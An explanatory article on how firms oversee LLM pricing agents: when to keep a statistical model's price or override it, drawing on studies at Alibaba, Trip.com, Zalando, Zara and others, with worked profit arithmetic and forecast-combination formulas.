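# Human oversight of LLM agents that set prices: when to keep to a statistical model's price and when to override it

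## How a statistical model, a pricing agent and a reviewer share a price decision

Airlines, hotels, ride-hailing companies and online shops commonly use software to set or suggest prices. This software usually contains a statistical model, which estimates from past sales how many units customers would buy at each price and then picks the price that best serves the firm's goal, such as profit. Some firms now add a large language model (LLM), which can read text that the statistical model can't use, such as customer reviews, news reports or a message from a buyer. The LLM can keep the statistical model's price or propose another. People oversee this process by approving individual prices in some firms, and by setting limits and reviewing the results afterwards in others.

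The difficulty is deciding how much influence the LLM should have over the price. The statistical model's price, based on thousands of past sales, is hard to beat on an ordinary day but can be badly wrong on an unusual one, and an LLM that reads the news may not reliably tell which kind of day it is. Direct evidence is recent and limited, and much of it comes from firms reporting on their own systems. Research on related problems, such as how people adjust sales forecasts, has to fill many of the gaps.

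### From past sales to an anchor

A statistical pricing model forecasts demand and chooses a price. In *Analytics for an Online Retailer*, Ferreira, Lee and Simchi-Levi describe how they built one for Rue La La, a website that sold designer clothes in events lasting one to four days. Most of the site's revenue came from products it had never sold before, so the model had to forecast demand for them from other products' sales.

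Those sales records understate demand. When a dress sells out on the first morning, the record shows only how many the shop had, though more customers may have wanted one. In one department, 51% of new items sold out before the event ended. The researchers therefore estimated the lost sales first. They then trained regression trees, which sort past products into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions and predict from each group's average. The inputs included the price, the discount from the manufacturer's suggested price, and the price relative to similar products in the same event. Finally, the researchers searched for the prices with the highest predicted revenue. They had to set the prices of competing products together, because a cheap sweater takes sales from the sweater beside it.

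From a field experiment, Ferreira and colleagues estimated that the tool raised revenue in the test group by about 9.7%, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 2.3% to 17.8%. Still, a model trained on past sales seems to have improved on the shop's earlier practice, which was to add a fixed markup to cost or match a competitor's price where that was lower.

An invented product shows the arithmetic. It costs the firm $40 a unit, and the model estimates that a price of *p* dollars sells 200 − *p* units a week. Weekly profit is then

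(*p* − 40) × (200 − *p*)

which peaks at $120, where the firm sells 80 units with a margin of $80 each and earns $6,400. That $120 is the *statistical anchor*: the price that a statistical model recommends from past data, before anyone adjusts it. With this demand curve, the weekly loss from a wrong price, in dollars, is the square of its distance from the best price. A price $10 off costs $100 a week and a price $40 off costs $1,600. Real demand is messier, but profit curves are often flat near the top in this way, so small departures cost little and large ones cost a lot.

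The peak stays at $120 only while customers behave as they did in the data. Rue La La's records held quantities, prices, dates, stock levels and product details such as brand, size and colour. None of these fields would show that an actress had worn the dress on television or that a rival had sold out of it.

### What a pricing agent reads

*Context* means information of that kind that is not among the statistical model's inputs. A *pricing agent* is an LLM with tools that proposes or sets a price, and it exists because it can use context.

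Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, runs a pricing agent on Tao Factory, a marketplace within its shopping site Taobao. *AIGP* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent decides discounts for about 200,000 products a day, with a focus on new ones. Its starting point, or anchor, comes from a neural network that predicts how sales respond to price changes. The agent receives that prediction in its prompt, along with sales and click figures, competitors' statistics, past prices, the product description, customer reviews and stored notes on the trade. It works through a fixed series of steps, one of which is to examine the network's prediction, then gives a price and a written rationale.

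For a children's desk, the statistical model recommended 0.71 of the list price. The agent chose 0.85, about 20% higher, reasoning that reviewers praised the quality and that the back-to-school season made parents less sensitive to price. For a three-layer steamer pot with almost no sales history, the model recommended 0.68 of the ¥70 list price. The agent chose 0.76, based on the average selling prices of one-layer and two-layer pots (¥38 and ¥44).

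Alibaba's researchers picked these two cases, and nobody can know how the desk would have sold at 0.71. Their randomised test is stronger evidence. It split roughly 200,000 products among several pricing methods and ran for more than 60 days. Ma and colleagues report that, over 14 days, the agent's products brought in 13.21% more total sales value than those priced by the statistical model alone. This is the firm's own figure, and it measures sales value rather than profit. The agent also had extra training on the platform's long-run results, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reading text. In an earlier workshop version of *AIGP*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that comparing the agent with a simpler neural network under the same guidance would strengthen their case, but they leave this for future work.

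### One price from data to shelf

For the invented product, the statistical model processes the latest sales overnight and returns its anchor of $120. The pricing agent receives this price and the context, which today includes a page on a rival's website marking the same product as out of stock. The agent can leave the price at $120 or propose an *override*, a price that departs from the statistical anchor because of context.

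The agent's *discretion* is how far, and in which cases, it may override without asking. For this product, two price ranges define it. The *approval band*, $108 to $132, is the range around the anchor within which the agent's price takes effect without human approval. The *hard limits*, $90 and $160, are the lowest and highest prices the system will accept. Ordinary software outside the language model enforces these limits, so they hold even if the agent misreads its instructions. A proposal outside the band but within the hard limits goes to a *reviewer*, the person who accepts, changes or rejects it.

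| The agent proposes | What happens next |
|---|---|
| $120 | The anchor stands and goes on sale |
| $126 | The override falls inside the approval band and goes on sale |
| $144 | The override falls outside the band, so it waits for the reviewer |
| $175 | The price breaks a hard limit, so the software refuses it |

The product and all these figures are invented, but the figures were chosen for a reason. If the anchor is right, an override to either edge of the approval band costs $144 a week, about 2% of profit. The firm can accept that loss while it finds out whether the agent is any good. At the hard limits, the loss would be $900 on the low side and $1,600 on the high side, so a firm would want a person to review the price before it took that risk.

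Tao Factory's checks are similar, but they are tied to the list price and yesterday's price instead of the anchor. A price must be between 0.5 and 1.0 times the list price, and it can change by at most 0.2 times the list price in a day. The software moves any proposal outside those bounds to the nearest permitted value. Ma and colleagues write that the agent takes about seven hours overnight to price the whole catalogue, and that the prices take effect the next day. No team could read 200,000 rationales every morning, and the researchers present them as material for later audits.

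At the other extreme, a person can review every price. *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (Miroshnichenko, 2026) describes a system for holiday lets in which a human accepts, modifies or rejects each recommended price before it applies. The recommended price is the product of three numbers: the going rate among comparable properties, a factor that an LLM derives from reviews and location and updates monthly, and a daily demand factor that the system keeps between 0.82 and 1.22. The system stores both the recommended price and the price the person approved. Without both, nobody could later tell whether the algorithm or the human was responsible for a booking. The paper has one author and uses data from one two-room property, so it is useful for showing where a reviewer fits into the process but provides little evidence on whether the arrangement is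 profitable.

Some designs do not let the LLM set the price. *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a tourism system in which the LLM reads customers' orders and picks the pricing rule that applies, ordinary software computes the price, and staff can confirm or override the choice of rule.

### The two opposite errors

A pricing agent can make a mistake by keeping the statistical model's price when conditions have changed and it is out of date, or by overriding a good model price for a bad reason.

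A statistical model's output can be badly out of date when a holiday changes demand. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines forecasts of ticket sales for one Chinese air route at the travel company Trip.com, so its figures concern demand, not prices. A statistical model that used only past sales predicted that sales would stay at their early February 2026 level through the Spring Festival, when sales on this route collapse. Its average error over the holiday was 263% of actual sales. An LLM agent checked the holiday calendar and replaced the forecast with sales from the same lunar calendar days of the previous year, which cut the error to 33%. A second statistical model had holiday dates among its inputs but still missed by 156%, because it applied a fairly uniform holiday effect that was much too small for this holiday.

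In the $120 example, suppose the rival's stock-out is real and raises weekly demand to 240 − *p*. The best price is now $140, which earns $10,000 a week. An agent that keeps the anchor earns $9,600.

The agent can also make the opposite error. Suppose demand has not changed, but the agent reads a few angry reviews that call the product overpriced and cuts the price to $100. The firm then earns $6,000 a week instead of $6,400. Both errors leave the price $20 from where it should be and cost the firm $400 a week, but the needless cut is easier to catch. The log shows its date and the agent's reason for it, whereas a day when the agent should have changed the anchor but didn't looks like any other day without a price change.

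A reason can be bad because the fact behind it is false, because that fact is irrelevant to demand, or because it comes from someone who already has a price in mind. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (Cohen and Hage-Youssef, 2026) studies the last problem in an experiment that has two language models act as pricing strategists and measures how far they favour information in the user's prompt over their own judgement.

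A fact may also be true and relevant but already reflected in the statistical model's price. Suppose the model has learned from five past Decembers, and its $120 price for December accounts for the gift season. An agent that reads about Christmas shopping and adds $15 has counted the season twice. To prevent this, Liao and colleagues instruct the agent to skip a revision if the statistical forecast already captures the event, and not to stack several revisions on the same dates unless each has its own evidence.

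A cautious blanket rule of always keeping the anchor would prevent one of these two errors, the bad override, but it would also remove the reason for having an agent. The firm would sell at the old price through every stock-out, festival and recall that the model has no data on. There may be few such days in a year, but they are when the anchor is furthest off.

The bold rule is to always accept the agent's price. Even an agent with no bias loses money under this rule if its prices scatter. Suppose the statistical model's price of $120 is right and the agent typically misses it by $15, as often above as below. Its average price is right, but its errors cost the firm $225 a week, because prices that are too low do not make up for prices that are too high. On most days there is no news worth acting on, and an agent that adjusts prices anyway loses money this way across the whole catalogue.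 Its rationales give little warning of these errors, since an LLM can justify $105 as fluently as $135.

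## What happens when people and language models override a statistical model

Most evidence on overrides comes from studies of people. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since the 1950s, and more recently several firms have measured what happens when their staff depart from a recommended forecast, order or price. Fewer studies have tested language models, and the most detailed one concerns ticket sales. The measured effects range from clear losses to clear gains, so an average across the studies would mean little. A more useful question is what the person or LLM knew that the statistical recommendation left out.

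### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared how well trained experts and simple formulas predicted outcomes such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. In nearly all the comparisons he found, the formula did at least as well as the expert.

Meehl also described a case in which anyone should abandon the formula. Suppose it gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and the forecaster then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare to be included in the formula, so the forecaster should override it and predict that the professor will stay at home.

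A broken leg justifies overriding the formula because both the fact and its effect are certain. Most facts that tempt people to override a formula are weaker, such as the professor looking tired at lunch or the film having poor reviews. A forecaster who adjusts for every such detail will sometimes be right, but over many evenings will usually do worse than the formula. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, similarly summarise later research as showing that people give too much weight to vivid but unreliable information, which helps in occasional cases and hurts in most. Allowing overrides only for broken legs therefore achieves little if the person in charge often mistakes weaker facts for broken legs.

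Price overrides are harder than Meehl's case in one respect, because the size of the effect matters as well as its direction. Meehl's forecaster only has to predict whether the professor will go to the cinema. A firm whose rival has sold out can probably charge more, but it still has to choose between $125 and $145.

### Planners who adjust sales forecasts

Planners in manufacturing and retail routinely adjust statistical sales forecasts, and whether an adjustment helps depends on its size and direction. In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies with actual sales. In three of the four companies, the planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Planners also did much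 better when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it. Their upward adjustments were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that they were optimistic about sales.

An earlier study by Nikolopoulos and others, which Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer cite, also found that large adjustments helped and small ones did not. This is probably because a planner needs a definite cause, such as a lost customer, to cut a forecast in half, but can change it by 3% on a hunch. If so, the size of an adjustment is only a sign that the planner had a good reason for it. An LLM told that large overrides work could make its small adjustments bigger, which would turn small errors into large ones.

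The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) compares the planners' result with a study in which departures from a prescribed policy helped only when they were small. A minimum size for overrides would be a poor substitute for checking the reason for each one.

### Overriding a strong recommendation and a weak one

Experts may appear to do well simply because the recommendation they replaced was poor. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports that merchants at a retailer of replacement car parts cut profitability by 5.77% when they overrode a data-driven tool. Their decisions were about stock rather than prices.

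That average combines two opposite effects. The overrides raised profitability for parts whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining parts. The tool can probably use a mature part's long sales record better than a person can, but a newer part has a short record, and a merchant may know something about the cars it fits. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) concludes that a firm should collect what its buyers know and add it to the algorithm's data.

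Discretion over price seems to have helped in car lending. In *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion*, Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin studied an American lender that quotes an interest rate for each loan and lets the car dealer negotiate the final rate with the customer. Their data covered 2,138,691 approved applications, and customers took the loan in 69% of cases. On loans without a manufacturer's subsidy, dealers changed the lender's rate about 60% of the time, and they raised it more than twice as often as they lowered it.

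Nobody randomised these rates, so the researchers had to infer what the dealers knew. They predicted each loan's rate from recorded facts, such as the borrower's credit risk and the size of the loan. The gap between that prediction and the actual rate should contain whatever the dealer added in negotiation. This gap was strongly related to whether customers accepted, which it would not have been if dealers had adjusted rates blindly. The pattern fits dealers charging more to customers who were willing to pay more. A similar analysis of an online lender that didn't negotiate found no such pattern, which supports this reading without proving it.

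On these estimates, the dealers' adjustments raised profit by about 11%. But Phillips and colleagues calculated that centrally optimised rates, with no negotiation, could have raised profit by up to a further 20%. The dealers had started from list prices that could have been much better. Phillips told Columbia Business School that negotiation adds much less value when a firm has already used its data well to set prices.

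An LLM pricing agent needs the same scrutiny. If a firm reports that its agent beat last year's prices, it may have shown only that those prices were bad. The relevant comparison is with the prices that the best statistical model the firm could have used would have set for the same products on the same days.

### Salespeople against models of themselves

Overrides can lose money even when the person's pricing policy is sound, because people apply their own policies inconsistently. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer tested this at an American metals retailer whose salespeople quote a price for each order. For each salesperson, they built a statistical model that predicted the price she would normally charge, given facts such as the cost of the metal, the size of the order and the client. The model applied her usual habits the same way every time. The researchers did not train it to find the most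 profitable price.

In an experiment covering more than 2,000 quotes over eight working days, the researchers randomly chose which quotes would come with the model's price. The salesperson could accept that price, adjust it or keep her own. Profit per product line was 11% higher on quotes where she saw the model's price. In effect, the model's prices reflected her own judgment made more consistent, without the influence of a bad morning or a client's memorable remark on the phone.

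This is the same kind of loss from scattered prices as in the $120 example, but in a real business. The salesperson already had a price in mind when she saw the statistical price, which served as a check, so the experiment doesn't show what she would have done if the model's price had been the default.

The researchers estimated how clients would have responded to different prices. Using the model for every quote would have raised expected profit by 4.9% over the salespeople's own prices. A mixed system would have raised it by 7.8%. This system used a second model to predict, for each quote, whether the salesperson or the model copying her pricing would earn more. It sent salespeople the more complex quotes, which had more items or metal that needed processing. According to Columbia Business School's summary of the research, it also sent them orders from new customers. These gains are simulated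 and depend on the demand estimates, but they suggest that salespeople do better than the model on unusual orders, where they are likely to have information the model lacks.

### What managers respond to when they change a price

Managers may also override a price because of a number the system already has. Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, introduced a system that recommended clearance prices, and a 2008 pilot in two countries raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. When Zara extended the system to more countries, many managers kept overruling it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca report that in the winter 2010 sales, managers followed the recommendation 61.0% of the time in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in franchise countries.

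Franchise managers set a lower price than the system recommended in 38.5% of cases and a higher one in 15.1%. Across all countries, the median recommendation for a given week was no markdown, while the managers' median markdown was 19.9%. The longer a group of products would take to sell out, the more likely managers were to overrule the system and the further they departed from its recommendation.

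The researchers conclude that managers were still following an old rule of thumb: clear the shelves by the end of the sale. The system was designed to maximise revenue, which sometimes means leaving a few coats unsold. The managers' pay also depended on revenue, so their incentives don't explain the conflict. Leftover stock was probably easier to see than lost revenue. The study measures how managers behaved, not what each override cost, but the pilot gives some reason to think that the recommended prices were better.

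Some store managers have shown similar habits. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes managers who delayed ordering when a system told them to order, and rushed to order when it didn't. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* reports that when a pharmacy chain let local managers set prices, they didn't use that freedom for two months, and then tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive.

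### Blocking overrides at Zalando

The most direct evidence on price overrides comes from Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. Its algorithm forecasts demand for each product at 15 possible discount levels and sets the price in each country. Managers who specialise in one kind of clothing can then override it with a deeper discount. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomised experiments in which the firm secretly blocked some of these overrides and kept the algorithm's price.

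For the first experiment, the researchers chose overrides that they expected to do badly. They used the firm's forecasts to compare profit margins under the manager's price and the algorithm's price, ranked the overrides by the difference and kept the worse half. The test covered 32,897 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. Where the firm blocked the override, prices were 30% higher, sales fell by 65% and profit rose by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because profit on these products was low to begin with. The researchers later split the products into two groups, one of which was losing money at the managers' prices.

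The second experiment covered the whole range, about 650,000 products in eight countries, for 13 days. This time the firm blocked good and bad overrides alike. Among the products that managers had tried to discount, revenue fell by 38% and profit showed no statistically significant change. The researchers split these overrides at the median of their ranking. Blocking the better half reduced profit. Blocking the worse half appeared to raise it, but that result was not statistically significant on its own.

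Some of the managers' overrides made money and others lost it. The firm could partly tell which were which in advance by forecasting profit at the model's price and at the manager's, without needing to know what the managers were thinking.

The bad overrides most likely came from managers choosing one discount for every country, while the algorithm could set a different price in each. The good ones are harder to explain. Managers may have spotted a fashion trend before it reached the sales data, but it seems odd that the firm's own forecasts could point to a better price than the one its algorithm had picked. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the algorithm was working within safety limits, such as a maximum weekly price change, and that managers could go beyond them. If so, some of the profitable overrides corrected the limits rather than the demand forecast. If an LLM agent repeatedly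 gains from overrides at the edge of such a limit, the firm should check whether the limit is too tight.

Neither experiment ran long enough to measure later discounts. A coat that doesn't sell at the higher price this fortnight may need a deeper discount next month.

### Hotels, where changing a price takes effort

Keeping an old price can also cost money, and managers may do it just because changing the price takes effort. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine hotels that received price recommendations from an outside company. Managers changed the price of a given room and arrival date about once a month, while the recommendation changed four times as often. Managers could accept a recommendation with one click, but to set a different price they had to open other screens and type it in.

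The researchers argue that this effort also distorts the advice. The company that designs the algorithm wants hotels to earn more and knows that managers ignore small changes, so it has a reason to exaggerate. The researchers fitted an economic model to the data and estimated that recommendations overstated the algorithm's new information by a factor of 1.2 on average, and by between 1.05 and 1.5 depending on the hotel. They inferred this exaggeration from the pattern of prices rather than observing it in the software.

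Suppose new bookings raise the best price for a room from $100 to $110. An adviser who exaggerates the change by a factor of 1.2 recommends $112. A manager who clicks to accept the recommendation sets the price $2 too high. Managers who typed in their own price moved it by an average of 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommendation, which here gives about $108.60. On any given day, though, a manager is most likely to do nothing and leave the price at $100.

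Managers' main problem was changing prices too rarely. Garcia and colleagues estimate that managers' decisions reduced the losses from wrong prices by only 1% to 2%, compared with never changing prices. Letting the algorithm set prices directly would have reduced those losses by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of that improvement would come from changing prices more often, and the rest from removing the exaggeration and sparing managers the work. The estimates also suggest that managers often had access to very precise information and rarely used it. These results come from a model, and no hotel tried full automation as part of the study.

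Tedium wouldn't keep an LLM from changing a price, so it could avoid this kind of inertia. A firm that replaces the manager with an LLM should still check the recommendations the LLM will receive. If someone tuned them to get a busy manager's attention, the LLM may start from an exaggerated price.

### Early tests with language models

The first comparisons between people and language models at this task now have mainly historical value. In *Human vs Large Language Models* (2023), Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru had 123 people and five LLMs forecast retail sales with the help of a statistical forecast. ChatGPT-4 and Bing performed about as well as the people, while ChatGPT-3.5, Bard and Llama 2 made larger errors. Both people and LLMs did worse during promotions, when knowledge from outside the sales record should help most. A more advanced statistical forecast did not reliably help either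 group.

All five models are several generations old, and none received feedback on its forecasts. Current agents can look up a calendar, retrieve last year's sales and run calculations, so the 2023 ranking is weak evidence about them. The largest test on prices is still Alibaba's randomised comparison on Tao Factory, where products priced by the agent brought in more sales value than those priced by the statistical model alone. That average gain doesn't show which overrides produced it, or how often the agent would have done better to leave the price unchanged.

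### How Trip.com's agent edits a forecast

The air-route study by Liao and colleagues at Trip.com shows individual overrides in more detail, but it covers daily ticket demand on one Chinese domestic route, not fares. A fall in demand doesn't by itself justify a lower fare. If people aren't travelling because they are already at home with their families, a cheaper ticket may not persuade many of them to fly.

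The system keeps the history, the statistical forecast and the revised forecast in separate columns of a table. The agent can change only the revised forecast. It can multiply, add to or cap the figures over a range of dates, or replace the figures for particular days. Software checks each edit and rejects any that would alter the history or the original forecast, so anyone can later compare the two forecasts with actual sales.

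Each revision also needs a record of its evidence and a confidence score. The agent's instructions suggest 0.9 when two strong pieces of evidence agree, 0.7 for one strong piece, 0.5 for weak or indirect evidence and 0.3 when the only basis is a user's request. For longer forecasts, the system looks up the dates of each holiday, compares past holiday sales with normal sales, and checks whether the statistical forecast already includes the effect. If it does, the LLM is told not to revise the forecast. This is only an instruction, so it offers less protection than the software check on the original forecast.

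In the Spring Festival test, the agent cut the average percentage error (MAPE) of TimesFM, a general-purpose statistical model that saw only past sales, from 262.76% to 32.84%. The original error was so high because TimesFM's forecast was several times actual sales on some days. Sales on the equivalent days in 2025 had been about 63% below the forecast. The agent separately revised the forecast for the six days before the holiday, when sales had also fallen the previous year.

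A longer test ran for 126 days and included four holidays. Liao and colleagues compared the agent with unadjusted TimesFM and with Prophet, a statistical model that had holiday dates among its inputs. Their average percentage errors were:

| Period in 2026 | TimesFM, unadjusted | Prophet | Agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New Year, 1–3 January | 51.5% | 38.7% | 4.65% |
| Spring Festival, 15–23 February | 241.9% | 167.5% | 29.79% |
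| Qingming, 4–6 April | 52.8% | 31.4% | 28.68% |
| Labour Day, 1–5 May | 103.2% | 37.6% | 12.15% |
| All 126 days | 38.1% | 27.3% | 18.91% |

For New Year, the agent multiplied the forecast for 1 and 2 January 2026 by 0.60, because on 1 January 2025 the route had sold 0.60 times as many tickets as on the following working day. This worked well, although a single pair of days is thin evidence. For Qingming, a spring holiday on which families tend graves, the agent revised only the Monday, whose forecast was close to that of a normal working day. The remaining error was large, and only slightly smaller than Prophet's.

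The agent loses its lead when errors are measured in tickets instead of percentages. Over the whole period, its average daily error was 185.7, against 182.9 for Prophet, in units that Trip.com had rescaled to hide the true volumes. The published figures imply that, on the 106 days outside the holidays, the average error was about 205 for the agent, 204 for unadjusted TimesFM and 153 for Prophet. So the agent seems to have left TimesFM's forecasts for ordinary days nearly unchanged, as it should have, but those forecasts were less accurate than Prophet's. An agent that revised Prophet's forecast might have beaten both this agent and Prophet, but the researchers did not test that combination.

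The agent was tested on whether it could learn from its mistakes over three ordinary weeks in January. After each week, the system stored a note comparing actual sales with the original forecast. In the second week, the agent's error was 13.15% with access to these notes, slightly worse than the 12.35% without them. The only note it had then showed first-week sales at 1.025 times the forecast, which was little help because second-week sales were 1.181 times the forecast. In the third week, when the agent had both figures, its error was 5.23% with the notes and 7.96% without them. One worse week and one better week are too few to show whether memory helps on average, but the second week shows that a recent, accurate and relevant observation can still be a poor guide to the next week.

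Much of the agent's success came from finding the same holiday in the previous year and copying or scaling its sales. A short program could do that for every holiday in the calendar, at lower cost and with less risk of a strange answer, but the study does not compare the agent with one. The LLM would be more useful for events nobody had thought to program, such as a sudden airport closure, but the published tests contain only known holidays.

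### What the useful overrides have in common

The overrides that worked usually drew on information that the statistical model lacked. TimesFM had no holiday calendar, and the metals salespeople's models had no data on how a client sounded. Zara's managers, by contrast, reacted to stock figures that the pricing system already had. A pricing agent can make the same mistake on a larger scale, because its prompt often includes sales and stock figures that the statistical model has already used. A firm should therefore give the agent a list of the model's inputs and require it to show that its reason for an override rests on information outside that list.

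A fact may be new to the model and still be hard to verify. Car dealers seem to have profited from impressions of customers that nobody else could check, so an override can be profitable without verifiable evidence. But a firm cannot tell good impressions from bad ones until it has seen many results, whereas someone can confirm a public holiday or a rival's stock-out before the price changes. Such confirmation matters more for a new LLM agent than for a dealer with a long record, because the agent has not yet shown that its judgment is reliable.

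Past cases show how large an adjustment should be. Trip.com's agent used what had happened on the same days a year earlier to decide how far to cut its forecast. Without such a record, a true and relevant fact shows only the direction of the adjustment. The merchants at the car-parts retailer did best on products with short sales histories, but they had probably watched many earlier parts go through the same stage, and that experience could have served as their record.

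No study randomised overrides according to these conditions, so the evidence for them comes from comparing quite different businesses. The conditions also don't always occur together. In the $120 example, the agent can confirm that the rival has sold out, and the statistical model doesn't have that information. But if the firm has never recorded what happened during earlier stock-outs, the agent has good reason to raise the price but almost no basis for choosing $140 over $125.

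## Deciding whether to override and by how much

When a pricing agent finds a relevant fact, it must decide whether the fact justifies departing from the statistical anchor and, if so, how far to move the price. Four questions can settle the first decision. For the second, a formula weighs the agent's estimate against the anchor based on how far each has missed in the past.

### Four questions before an override

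The questions draw on the override studies above, though nobody has tested them as a set. The agent should take them in order:

1. Is the fact missing from the statistical model's inputs?
2. Has a source that neither the customer nor a rival controls confirmed it?
3. Does a past case show how much such a fact changes the best price?
4. When will the fact stop being true?

If any answer is missing, the agent keeps the anchor or asks a person.

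The first question needs to be asked more than once. The invented product's model processes new sales every night, so a long stock-out at a rival eventually raises the anchor without an override. If the anchor has risen from $120 to $130 and the agent still adds the original $20, the firm charges $150 when the best price is $140.

For the second question, the rival's web page is weak evidence because the rival can easily change a label on it. A distributor's stock list is better evidence. Two news sites that repeat the rival's press release count as one source, the rival itself.

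The third question is how large the override should be. A past case can help answer it even if it comes from a similar product, as long as someone recorded what happened to that product's sales. The fourth question is when the override should end, since a good override can become a bad one. Once the rival restocks, a price of $140 costs the firm $400 a week until someone notices. An override for a holiday can expire when the holiday ends. For a stock-out, the agent can set an expiry date a few days ahead and check again then. If the agent doesn't renew the override, software restores the anchor.

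| What the agent reads | Result of the four questions | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The gift season has begun, and the model has data on five past Decembers | Fails the first | Keep the anchor |
| A customer writes that a rival now charges $100 | Fails the second | Keep the anchor, or have someone check |
| An actress used the product on television last night | Fails the third, as the firm has no similar case | Ask a person |
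| A distributor's list shows the rival out of stock until Friday, and the firm has records of earlier stock-outs | Passes all four | Override until Friday |

Whether to ask a person depends mostly on the money involved. Doubt about a product can justify ten minutes of someone's time if the product earns $6,400 a week, but not if it earns $60.

### What a wrong price costs

A little algebra shows why the loss in the $120 example grows with the square of the pricing error. Write weekly sales as *a* − *p*, where *p* is the price and *a* measures the strength of demand (200 in a normal week). With a unit cost of $40, weekly profit is

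(*p* − 40) × (*a* − *p*)

This is zero when the price is $40 and again when it is *a*, so the peak lies halfway between, at (*a* + 40)/2. Now suppose the firm misses that price by *d* dollars. Its margin is (*a* − 40)/2 + *d* and its sales are (*a* − 40)/2 − *d*. Multiplying them gives

profit = ((*a* − 40)/2)² − *d*²

The first term is the highest possible profit, so the loss is *d*². If each extra dollar drove away *b* customers instead of one, the loss would be *b* × *d*².

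Straight-line demand is a simplification, but *Dynamic Pricing with Adversarially-Censored Demands* (2025) describes it as widely used in pricing research. A similar result holds for curved demand. *Fairness-aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models* (2021) uses the fact that, when the revenue curve is smooth, the revenue lost by charging a price near the best one is at most a constant times the square of the difference between the two prices.

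The same arithmetic shows the value of confirming a fact. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the rival has sold out, and the best price is $140 if it has and $120 if it hasn't. Keeping the anchor has an expected loss of $280 a week, while charging $140 has an expected loss of $120 a week. The best compromise is to charge $134, which reduces the expected loss to $84 a week. A phone call that confirms whether the rival has sold out could save that $84.

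On these figures, a partial override does better than waiting for confirmation, which seems to count against the second question. But the 70% would usually be the agent's own guess. And if customers learn that unconfirmed claims change the price, they will make more of them, and a smaller share will be true.

### Weighing the agent's estimate against the anchor

Suppose the fact has passed all four questions and the agent estimates that the best price is $150. The firm can move a fraction *w* of the way from the anchor to that estimate, so the price is the anchor plus *w* times the gap between them.

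Let *A* be the variance of the anchor's error and *C* the variance of the agent's. If both are right on average and their errors are independent, the expected loss is

(1 − *w*)² × *A* + *w*² × *C*

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

*w* = *A* / (*A* + *C*)

The expected loss is then *AC* / (*A* + *C*), which is lower than either *A* or *C*. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of such methods, traces this approach to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger on combining pairs of forecasts.

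In both cases below, the agent estimates $150 with a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of $20, so *C* is 400.

| | Ordinary day | Situation the model has never seen |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anchor | $120 | $120 |
| Anchor's typical error | $10 | $30 |
| Weight on the agent | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Resulting price | $126 | $141 |
| Expected weekly loss, anchor alone | $100 | $900 |
| Expected weekly loss, agent alone | $400 | $400 |
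| Expected weekly loss, weighted price | $80 | $277 |

The $126 price can take effect immediately, while the $141 price needs the reviewer's approval. The two cases differ only in the anchor's reliability; the agent's estimate and its accuracy are the same in both.

On ordinary days, giving the agent a weight of 0.2 gains only $20 a week on a profit of about $6,400. If the agent's typical error is really $30 rather than the assumed $20, that gain disappears and the expected loss returns to $100, the same as ignoring the agent. Even if the error is $20, any weight above 0.4 would be worse than ignoring the agent. In the unusual situation, the same misjudgement of the agent's error leaves an expected loss of $517, still far below the $900 expected from ignoring the agent. A firm can therefore keep to the model's price on ordinary days at almost no cost and focus on measuring errors in unusual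 situations.

### When the agent repeats what the model already knows

An agent that reads the same sales figures as the statistical model will tend to make the same mistakes. If one bulk order inflated last week's sales, both will price too high. With a correlation of *r* between their errors, the best weight becomes

*w* = (*A* − *r*√(*AC*)) / (*A* + *C* − 2*r*√(*AC*))

On the ordinary day, √(*AC*) is 10 × 20 = 200. At a correlation of 0.5, the numerator is 100 − 100 = 0, so the agent's estimate gets zero weight, however well the agent explains it.

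Above that correlation, the weight on the agent's estimate turns negative, which would move the price away from that estimate. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives the general threshold as the smaller typical error divided by the larger. It also notes that highly correlated errors make the weights hard to estimate, and that keeping the weights between 0 and 1 adds a small bias but greatly improves stability. For a pricing agent, a negative weight is best treated as zero.

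In the unusual situation, a correlation of 0.5 between the agent's errors and the anchor's raises the agent's weight to 0.86 and the price to about $146. The expected loss also rises, from $277 to $386, because the anchor now corrects few of the agent's mistakes. That is only slightly below the $400 from using the agent alone, so the higher weight doesn't mean the agent has become more useful.

Showing the agent the statistical model's price can also make the agent's errors correlate with the model's. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) identifies the same problem among human experts who exchange information before they report. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, found that even an irrelevant number placed before a question shifted the answers of four small language models.

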